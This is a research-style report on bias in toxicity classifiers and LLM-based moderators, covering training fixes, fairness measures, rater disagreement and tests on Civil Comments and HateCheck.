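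For three groups, Surana checked how many harmless comments scored above 0.99. With standard training, none did. After reweighting, 3.8% of harmless comments about white people did, along with 2.5% of those about Muslims and 4.3% of those about gay or lesbian people. These percentages represent about seven, five and four comments, so the differences between groups mean little.

One of them reads "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with group DRO. Another published example calls people in Charlottesville "Nazi scum", which many readers would consider toxic, so some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

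### Why separate thresholds did not help

Surana tried to narrow the error gaps without retraining by using the validation comments to find the best threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 for each identity. On the test comments, the gap under standard training shrank from 19.9 to 19.7 points for white people and from 3.8 to 3.0 for Christians, but grew from 9.3 to 11.2 points for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women.

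Surana attributes the failure to harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. That explanation fits the reweighted classifier better than the classifier in this experiment, which gave very few harmless comments extreme scores. A simpler explanation is that the scores of toxic and harmless comments about white people overlap across the whole scale. The subgroup AUC for these comments was only 0.763, and about a third of them were toxic, so any threshold misclassifies many of them. The validation groups were probably about as small as the test groups, which would also make the chosen thresholds unreliable.

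### Leaving uncertain comments to moderators

A site can let the classifier decide only the comments it is most confident about and send the rest to human moderators, which researchers call abstention. Surana measured confidence as the score or 1 minus the score, whichever was higher. The last three columns show how many points higher each group's error rate was than the background's under standard training.

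| Share decided by the classifier | Overall error rate | White | Muslim | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Sending 30% of comments to moderators removed most of the errors overall and nearly closed the gap for comments about women. But the error rate for comments about white people was still more than 11 percentage points above the background rate. Jones and colleagues warned of this in 2021 in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

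The remaining errors for comments about white people are probably mostly missed abuse. At 70%, the classifier labels only comments for which its confidence is well above 0.9, and standard training gave only about one harmless comment about white people a toxicity score that high. Moderators who reviewed only the uncertain cases would miss the toxic comments that the classifier passed with high confidence.

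Abstention worked less well after reweighting and failed after group DRO. With group DRO, the classifier's error rate rose as it abstained on more comments, and its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

### Choosing which errors to accept

All of Surana's subgroup results come from small samples, ranging from 83 comments about Jewish people to 566 about women. The uncertainty intervals account for which test comments were sampled but not for variation between training runs. The general direction of the changes is more reliable than the ranking of methods for any one group.

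| Change in training | Errors that become rarer | Errors that become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by label | Missed abuse | Flags on harmless comments |
| Reweighting by identity and label | Harmless comments about a group scoring above toxic background comments | Toxic comments about a group scoring below harmless background comments; harmless comments with very high scores |
| Group DRO by identity and label, in Surana's test | The same as for reweighting by identity and label, but mostly with smaller gains | The same, plus worse calibration for almost every group |
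| Product of experts with *UNMASK*'s cues instead of simpler ones | Flags on harmless comments about a group | Missed abuse of the group |

Surana considers reweighting the more defensible choice in practice. That is reasonable for a site that uses scores only to decide which comments moderators read first, since reweighting moves harmless comments about a group down the queue. But on a site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.9, standard training would have wrongly removed far fewer comments than reweighting in all three groups for which Surana published the figures.

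## Does a gap between groups prove that the classifier is biased?

If a classifier flags harmless comments about gay people more often than harmless comments about Christians, it may be reacting to the word "gay". The gap can also arise because comments about gay people are harder to judge or deal with more heated subjects, or because raters labeled them differently. The false positive rates (FPRs) alone don't show which explanation is right.

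### Unequal error rates from accurate scores

Suppose a classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 60% of the comments scored 0.6 are toxic, whatever group they mention. A site flags everything above 0.5. One hundred comments mention group A and another 100 mention group B, and each comment scores either 0.1 or 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments scored 0.1 | 80 | 50 |
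| Comments scored 0.6 | 20 | 50 |
| Toxic comments expected | 20 | 35 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |
| Toxic comments missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic | 60% | 60% |

A harmless comment is three times as likely to be flagged in group B, even though the site treats comments with the same risk of being toxic the same way. This happens because group B has more comments in the range where toxicity is uncertain.

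The AUC-based measures have the same problem. With group A as the background, the AUC is 0.75 within A and 0.77 within B, but the BPSN AUC for B is only 0.65, which would normally suggest that the classifier over-flags B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a site applies the same standard to everyone depends on the cases at the margin, meaning those close to the threshold. An FPR averages over all harmless cases, including those far from the margin, so it also depends on how risk is distributed in each group. The idea comes from research on human decisions such as police searches. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) shows that a group's search rate and the success rate of those searches can be poor guides to how much suspicion police require before searching,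 so it estimates that level of suspicion directly.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant in the United States is to be rearrested. *Fairness in machine learning* recounts that journalists found it had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who were not rearrested. But Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested, and the overall rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

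The paper overstates the result when it says that a calibrated predictor always has a higher FPR for the group with the higher base rate (here, the share of toxic comments). If a third group had 100 comments that all scored 0.4, 40 of them would be toxic, yet its FPR would be zero. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) proves that error rates must differ under an extra condition, which is roughly that one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as the score rises. Groups A and B meet this condition.

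Equalising the FPRs in the example would require treating the same score differently in the two groups. The site could publish about two-thirds of group B's comments scored 0.6 while holding back all of group A's. The alternative is to be stricter with group A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this approach with simulated groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The FPRs matched only after the threshold for the group with the 30% base rate was lowered to 0.30. On a comment site, a threshold that low would mean flagging comments that are probably harmless.

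### The burden on harmless commenters

Even if differences in risk explain the gap, someone who writes a harmless comment about group B still faces a 31% chance of being flagged, partly because other people write abusive comments about the same group.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) accepts that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but argues that they still matter when the groups differ by race or another protected trait. Such gaps are a reason to check the data more carefully, because records about groups that have suffered discrimination are especially likely to be wrong. They are also a reason to ask whether a decision compounds an earlier injustice. If Black people attract more abuse online, and a site therefore holds back more harmless comments about them, the site adds to the harm done by the abuse.

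This reply is sound, but it doesn't mean a site must use separate thresholds, because a classifier that better separates toxic from non-toxic comments can narrow the gap with a single threshold. Suppose an improved version gave a score of 0.9 to three-fifths of the comments now scored 0.6 and 0.15 to the rest, and remained perfectly calibrated. The FPR would fall to 1.5% for group A and 4.6% for group B. In group B, the site would miss 8 toxic comments instead of 5, but its total errors would fall from 25 to 11.

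### Does difficulty explain the gaps in Civil Comments?

The published error rates fit this explanation well. For the WILDS classifier trained with group DRO by label, the eight identities rank in almost the same order by FPR as by share of toxic comments. Comments about Black people rank highest on both measures, and comments about Christians rank lowest. Only comments about men and about "other religions" swap places.

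However, a classifier that relied on identity words would produce the same order, because it would learn to associate toxicity with the words that appear most often in toxic comments. Calibration can't show whether a classifier is biased either. About 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, so a program that gave each of them a score of 0.28, regardless of the rest of the text, would be perfectly calibrated for that group. With a threshold of 0.25, it would flag them all. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.

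Equal error rates can be just as misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately discarded information about Black defendants. The FPRs for Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76.

Difficulty explains a classifier's errors less well in moderation than in predicting crime. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will be rearrested, but a toxicity classifier has the full text of the comment, which is all that the raters saw. If nearly every rater agrees that a comment is harmless, a score of 0.6 reflects a fault in the classifier. Difficulty can't explain the score of "I am a gay man", for example. It is a better explanation for errors on comments that careful readers disagree about.

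### Do raters from the mentioned group judge differently?

All these error rates are valid only if the labels are right. Jigsaw and Google researchers tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* by having three pools of raters judge the same 25,500 comments. The pools were African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control group of people who were neither. A third of the comments were chosen for mentioning Black people and a third for mentioning LGBTQ people. Five raters from each pool judged every comment, for a total of 382,500 sets of answers.

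The average differences were small. The odds that the control pool would rate a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. Toxicity ratings did not differ statistically significantly between the control and African American pools. The pools differed more over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

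These averages are far too close to explain a threefold gap in FPR. But they cover all 25,500 comments, so the difference may be larger for comments about a pool's own group. Averaging also cancels out disagreements in opposite directions. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. Another comment called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters found it toxic, while none of the control raters did. If a classifier flags the second comment, that counts as a false positive under the control pool's labels but as a correct decision under the LGBTQ pool's.

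Those examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences. More generally, the control pool's average rating differed from each of the other two pools' averages by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Some of these differences are due to chance. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two sets of five raters from the same population will differ by at least one point more than a tenth of the time. The study found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with no difference. But if raters of every background disagree more among themselves about comments that mention an identity, chance would contribute to this pattern too. Researchers could measure how much it contributes by comparing two control pools.

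Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found larger differences with other material. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 machine-generated posts and versions of them with added conversation. The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic.

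The result for LGBTQ people is the opposite of that in the Civil Comments study, where LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely to see toxicity. The studies used different texts, and Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets, while raters in the earlier study judged whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion. It would therefore be unsafe to correct the Civil Comments labels by assuming that outsiders are always too strict or always too lenient.

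### Raters' beliefs

Raters' beliefs can matter more than their group identity. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). Black raters found these posts more offensive than white raters did, but only by 0.3 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, beliefs account for about 26% of the variation between raters and race for about 1%.

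In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The links with beliefs were weaker but in the same direction. Conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive. In the first experiment, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how they rated such posts.

Recruiting raters from the group a comment mentions therefore corrects only part of the problem, and it can hide differences within that group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders assumes that each community has a single view. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half give no demographic information about their raters, so they don't allow even that comparison. Only three report raters' political leanings.

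### Why a classifier that copies biased labels can look fair

Suppose a test set has 100 comments about a group, 80 harmless and 20 toxic, but raters mistake 20 of the harmless ones for toxic. A classifier that reproduces the raters' labels exactly has a measured FPR of zero. Its real FPR is 25%, because it flags 20 of the 80 harmless comments. A better classifier, which flags only the 20 toxic comments, would look worse on the standard measures because it appears to miss half of the 40 comments labeled toxic.

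The FPR gap, BPSN AUC and worst-group accuracy all depend on the same labels, so changing the measure doesn't help. Biased labels can also make a gap appear where there is none, for example when a classifier catches veiled hostility that the raters missed.

*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* tested what happens when developers have many biased labels and a few better ones. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the human raters in Civil Comments, stopped the training early so that the networks made more mistakes, and used them to label new comments. These networks were more biased than the human raters. The resulting training data had 878,620 comments with machine labels and 46,232 with human labels.

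The team compared several ways of training BERT on this mixture:

| Training data | Overall AUC | Result on the bias measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 94.2–94.3% | Least bias on the negative AEG |
| Both kinds, treated alike | 94.2–94.3% | Not best on any measure |
| Both kinds, then human labels alone | 94.9% | Best subgroup and BPSN AUCs |

No method was best on every measure. Training on all the data and then again on the human labels gave the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs, but those measures tend to rise whenever a classifier becomes more accurate. The negative AEG hardly differed between methods. With every method, including training on human labels alone, harmless comments about a group got higher toxicity scores than other harmless comments roughly 68% of the time, so the machine labels had added very little to this shift.

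Expecting 50% from an unbiased classifier means assuming that harmless comments carry similar risks in every group. In the calibrated example, harmless comments from group B outscore those from group A about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The experiment also used the human labels as the correct answers, so it couldn't detect any bias that the classifiers had copied from the raters.

### Changing only the identity term

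Comments about different groups also differ in topic and wording. People may mention Christians in discussions of charity and Muslims in arguments about terrorism. A classifier that reacted only to words like "attack" would then have a higher FPR for comments about Muslims. Template sentences avoid this problem by changing only the identity term, and a counterfactual test makes the same change in real comments.

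Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give an example in which a classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Neither a difference in topic nor a mistaken label in the test data can explain that result. They measure the effect with this formula:

Counterfactual gap of comment x = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all substitutions x′

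Here f is the classifier's score. If a comment scores 0.60 and three substitutions score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55, the differences are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, and the gap is their average, 0.25. The result for a dataset is the average gap over all comments that contain a term from the list. Like the equality gap, this measure has no sign, so it doesn't show which groups get the higher scores.

The main difficulty is that some substitutions change a comment's meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. The same applies to comments that use a stereotype about one group. Garg and colleagues reason that this happens less often in harmless comments than in toxic ones, so they analyse the two separately and concentrate on the harmless ones. Separating the comments this way makes the test partly dependent on the labels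 again.

Other substitutions produce odd sentences. Changing one word in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", and a classifier might score the new sentence differently because the combination is unusual. Substitution is harder still in comments with several identity terms. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that researchers had mostly tested these methods on short texts or on texts with one identity term, and proposes changing several terms together.

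A gap of zero doesn't rule out bias. If a developer replaces every identity word with the same marker before a comment is scored, swapping one identity word for another can't change the score. The classifier can still give high scores to harmless comments about gay people because of other words that are common in comments on that topic. A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups on real comments, yet give scores that depend on the identity term in sentences that the test data don't contain.

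Contrast pairs test the opposite ability by keeping a word and changing how it is used. Sabadin and colleagues use HateCheck examples such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and a sentence that uses "queer" as an insult. A classifier that gives both a high score is reacting to the word, and one that gives both a low score is missing the abuse. A substitution test could miss the second failure, because the classifier might give equally low scores to insults against every group.

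### Evidence that would separate the explanations

No single check is enough, but the explanations predict different results.

| Check | Result that points to the classifier | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compare comments with the same score | Comments about the group are toxic less often than others with that score | They are toxic equally often, so differences in risk may explain the gap |
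| Have many new raters judge the supposed false positives | Nearly all call them harmless | Raters are divided, or most call them toxic |
| Replace the identity term in harmless comments | Scores fall, although the meaning stays much the same | Scores hardly change, so other words or the topic may be responsible |
| Compare comments on the same topic and of similar length | The gap remains | The gap disappears |

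The second check has to distinguish careless labels from real differences of opinion. *ToxiREX* (2026), which presents a dataset of comments with their conversations, sorts cases of annotator disagreement into mistakes, answers that were both correct, consequences of an earlier disagreement, and disagreements with none of these explanations. The categories were hard to apply, partly because one answer often depends on another, but researchers could still sort a classifier's false positives in a similar way. They should correct mistaken labels and count comments that divide careful raters as disputed, not as clear errors by the classifier.

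*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether raters' demographic groups help explain why opinions on disputed comments are polarised. Ethnicity and gender consistently did, even when few raters came from the groups concerned. If a classifier's false positives are concentrated among comments that divide raters by ethnicity or gender, the measured gap depends partly on whose judgment the labels represent.

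When a group has too few raters, researchers can try to predict how its members would rate a comment. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a model on the text, raters' demographics and their answers to questions about online life. Its average error in predicting individual ratings on a five-point scale was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for a model that used only the text. Researchers could use predictions with errors of that size to help choose which comments to have rated again, but the predictions are a poor substitute for actual ratings.

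Researchers could start with the 25,500 comments that the three pools have already rated and calculate a classifier's FPR for comments about gay people twice, once with the control pool's labels and once with the LGBTQ pool's. If the gap between this rate and the rate for other comments stayed the same, differences between these two pools could not explain it. Five raters per pool are too few to settle a single disputed comment, because the shares of each pool that call it toxic could differ by about 60 percentage points by chance. Reducing that margin to 30 points would take about 22 raters from each pool. But averaging over 300 disputed comments would reduce it to less than four points, even with five raters per pool.

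## Do large language models over-flag the same groups?

Large language models wrongly flag many harmless comments, but recent tests give only weak evidence that they over-flag the same groups as older classifiers. The question matters more now because Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to replace it for many uses.

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Developers can use one as a toxicity classifier by prompting it with the comment, a question and usually a definition of toxicity, then treating its answer as the label. They can also train it further on texts marked as safe or unsafe, which produces a guard model. Prompting requires no labeled comments, so a prompted model doesn't necessarily pick up the skew of any one labeled dataset. But the text it was trained on carries its own associations with words like "gay" and "Muslim".

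In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used prompts to label Civil Comments. In the main prompt, they repeated Jigsaw's question to its raters, with the same definitions, and asked for the letter of one of the four answers. They counted a comment as flagged if the model chose "very toxic" or "toxic".

### From an answer to a score

A letter is not a score between 0 and 1, so the measures based on AUC need a substitute. With yes-or-no answers, many pairs of comments are tied, and counting each tie as half gives:

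BPSN AUC = ½ × (share of toxic background comments flagged + share of non-toxic subgroup comments not flagged)

If a model flags 65% of toxic background comments and 19% of harmless comments about a group, the result is ½ × (0.65 + 0.81), or 0.73. This figure describes the model only at the threshold implied by the prompt, so it lacks AUC's main advantage of summarizing performance across all thresholds.

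Researchers can get a finer score by asking the model for a rating from 0 to 100, as Yue and Vance did with two of Anthropic's Claude models. If the model's weights are public, they can instead read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Yue and Vance added the probabilities of the two letters that stood for toxic answers and divided by the total for all four letters. The resulting score is not necessarily calibrated. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the toxic answers a probability above one half for 57% of the comments, although raters found only 7.6% toxic.

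A third option is to ask the model how confident it is. Wang and Song did this with four models and found that some models' reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than others'. The AUC was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash but 0.778 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes. A score built from such answers would put many misjudged comments at the wrong end of the scale.

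The prompt also affects how many comments a model flags. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged about 20% of a sample of Civil Comments when Yue and Vance reversed the order of the answers, and 26% when the prompt included sixteen labeled examples. Repeating the main prompt in a later batch changed 2.4% of the verdicts. The gap a model shows between two groups may therefore change with the prompt.

### HELM's yes-or-no question

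HELM, a suite of tests for language models, uses Civil Comments to check whether models can recognise toxicity. The model receives a comment followed by the question "Is the passage above toxic?" and has to answer "True" or "False". The question doesn't define "toxic".

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, reanalysed the published answers of 56 models to 2,000 of these prompts. Half of the comments mention Black people and half mention white people, and 29.4% of them are toxic. For each model, the researchers calculated its accuracy and its demographic-parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of the two sets that the model called toxic. Seven of the models show the range:

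| Model | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 29.5% | 0.2 points |
| LLaMA 7B | 43.8% | 44.0 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.5% | 10.7 points |
| text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE-Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 points |

Four models, including text-ada-001, had a gap of zero and an accuracy of 70.6%, exactly what a program that flagged nothing would get. OPT-66B's results were close to those of a program that flagged everything. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than a program that flagged nothing, and the best of them was ahead by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of about two points.

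Kher and colleagues reason that a fair classifier should call the same share of both sets of comments toxic. In the WILDS test data, however, comments that mention Black people are toxic about three percentage points more often than those that mention white people. If the HELM comments are similar, a perfect classifier would have a gap of that size. The gap also has no sign, so it doesn't show which group a model flagged more often.

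A very large gap is more informative. RedPajama-INCITE-Base 3B must have flagged at least 76% of one set. If about 30% of that set was toxic, the model flagged at least about two-thirds of the harmless comments in it. Fourteen models had gaps above 20 points, far more than a small difference in toxicity could explain. Unless the prompts for the two sets differed in some other way, these models' flags depended on the group mentioned or on something correlated with it.

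Rewarding a small gap can also select useless models. Kher and colleagues rank models by accuracy minus a weighted gap. When the weight exceeds 0.3, the four models that apparently flag nothing rank highest.

All 56 models are early ones, from the generations of GPT-3 and Llama 2. Their answers were so close to guesswork that they provide little evidence about current models.

### Language models on news comment threads

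Yue and Vance tested newer models on a much larger scale, using 1.25 million Civil Comments posts arranged in their original reply threads. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen2.5-7B labeled all the posts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four open models labeled a sample of about 61,000. The table compares some of these models with two classifiers trained on labeled comments and with a single human rater, who is judged against the majority of the comment's other raters.

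| Classifier | Share of comments flagged | Toxic comments caught | False positive rate (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, threshold of 0.5 | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% |
| Haiku's 0–100 rating, highest-rated comments only | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% |
| Detoxify-unbiased, threshold of 0.6 | 7.0% | 69.5% | 1.8% |
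| s-nlp RoBERTa, threshold of 0.5 | 8.3% | 76.2% | 2.7% |

Haiku flagged harmless comments almost three times as often as a human rater did, partly because of the threshold used. When Yue and Vance flagged only the comments Haiku rated most toxic, to match the share that human raters flagged, the false positive rate fell to 5.2%, but Haiku caught barely a third of the toxic comments.

The two trained classifiers do much better, but they had probably learned from many of the comments in the test. Their developers trained them on Civil Comments labels, and Yue and Vance took the test threads from the competition's training file.

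Yue and Vance found that the language models tended to mistake harmless comments for toxic ones when they contained the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a human rater, the rate rose only from 6% to 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". When the researchers rewrote the pronouns in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

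Some of these flags are defensible. Many readers would take "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as an insult, though no rater called it toxic. But the pattern is just as strong among comments in which no rater saw any kind of toxicity. Haiku's flag rate on those comments rises from 8% to 43%.

Yue and Vance also report that mentioning an identity group raised false positive rates up to 3.6-fold. This figure comes from the seven trained classifiers in the study, not the language models. The classifiers are Detoxify, Detoxify-unbiased, IMSYPP, s-nlp RoBERTa, martin-ha DistilBERT, a hate-speech model from Dynabench and an offensive-language model from CardiffNLP. The researchers ran each at two thresholds, and 3.6 is the highest of the fourteen results.

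The ratio confirms that over-flagging of identity mentions persists in classifiers that people can still download, but it doesn't show how many people such errors affect. About 14% of the comments mention an identity group. For a classifier with an overall FPR of 2%, a 3.6-fold increase would mean an FPR of about 1.5% for comments without a mention and 5.3% for those with one. The ratio also pools all groups, so it can't show whether comments about gay people fared worse than comments about Christians.

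### The same sentences about seven groups

Wang and Song tested language models on HateCheck, a 2021 suite of test sentences. It contains 421 templates that use the same wording for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the sentences to four models from Chinese companies. The prompt named hate speech as the subject, without defining it, and asked for a label, a confidence and a brief reason. For each template, they subtracted a model's average error on the other six groups from its error on one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right). The group's excess error is the average of these differences over all templates.

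| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates judged differently depending on the group | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. It did not predict the gap between groups, since the model with the lowest balanced accuracy treated them most evenly.

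The models' stated reasons suggest why the misses happen. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. It missed 30 hateful templates about women that it caught for other groups, and in 22 of them the reasons differed in this way. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these explanations would still mislead a moderator who relied on them.

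Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. They correctly conclude that a definition does not close the gap, but the test was too imprecise to rule out an effect, since a reduction of about four points would also fit the data.

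The definition did clearly affect results for another group, immigrants. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The omission appears as the stated reason in some of the model's answers.

False positives followed a different pattern. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged contained slurs that group members use among themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With only 96 harmless templates, this excess is three or four sentences.

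Most of the gap in false positives therefore came from the choice of test sentences. The flags on reclaimed slurs are still harmful, because a site using GLM would remove friendly messages written mostly by members of those groups. Earlier systems had the same weakness. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four systems in HateCheck's original tests were only about 18% to 40% accurate on sentences with reclaimed slurs.

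MiniMax also flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to object to it, which silences people who defend the targeted group. This error affected all groups alike, so it doesn't show up as excess error.

### Why templates and real comments can disagree

Trained classifiers over-flag identity mentions in Civil Comments, while language models show little sign of doing so on HateCheck. These results are compatible because the two studies tested different systems on different texts and used different questions. HateCheck tests for hate speech, which must target a group, so it labels "You are human garbage" non-hateful, even though the sentence is toxic under the Civil Comments definition.

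The texts may matter most, because real comments about different groups differ in topic, tone and how often they address another reader. For example, Haiku flagged about 12% of harmless comments without a second-person word such as "you" and 29% of those with at least one. Suppose 30% of harmless comments about one group address another reader, compared with 60% of those about a second group that comes up more often in arguments. The FPR would then be about 17% for the first group and 22% for the second, even if the model ignored identity terms.

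A substitution test would correctly find no bias from the identity term itself, but people who write harmless comments about the second group would still have more of them removed.

Researchers could check how often this happens without running a language model again, because Yue and Vance have released the models' labels. They could match these labels with the identity annotations in Civil Comments, calculate Haiku's FPR for each identity, and then repeat the calculation for comments with the same number of second-person words. The number of second-person words would not explain any gap between identities that remained.

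### Guard models and commercial services

Evidence on guard models comes mainly from comparisons between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the speakers' accuracy in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

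More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew. One system over-flagged most often and failed to flag toxic text most often in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if researchers report only false positives.

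These results suggest that training a model specifically for moderation has not stopped it from relying on surface features of the text. They don't show how guard models treat English comments about different groups.

A 2024 audit of commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All of them also missed hostile messages that avoid such terms, especially those aimed at LGBTQIA+ people, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others.

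### Have the models already seen the test?

The Civil Comments texts have been public since the plugin closed, and the labels since 2019, so a language model may have been trained on both. If it had memorised the labels, its measured FPR would be too low for every group, and gaps between groups might disappear on the test data but remain on new comments.

Yue and Vance's results show little sign that Haiku memorised the dataset's labels. Its agreement with the raters' majority was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. Paraphrasing also made little difference: Haiku flagged 28.4% of the clearly harmless replies deep in a thread in their original wording, and 26.7% after another model paraphrased them but kept the word "you". Neither check rules out that Haiku learned more general habits from the dataset.

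The same concern applies to HateCheck, whose sentences have been public since 2021. Scores above 95% could partly reflect models having seen them in training, and Wang and Song don't test for this. Memorisation would be more likely to hide differences between groups than to create them, so it is a less likely explanation for the gap for women than for the near absence of gaps in false positives.

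Older classifiers may also have influenced language models indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research that used Perspective and counted 29 papers in which developers used it to remove toxic text from training data. If Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless texts about gay people, this filtering would have removed many of them, leaving fewer harmless examples of the word "gay" for the model to learn from.
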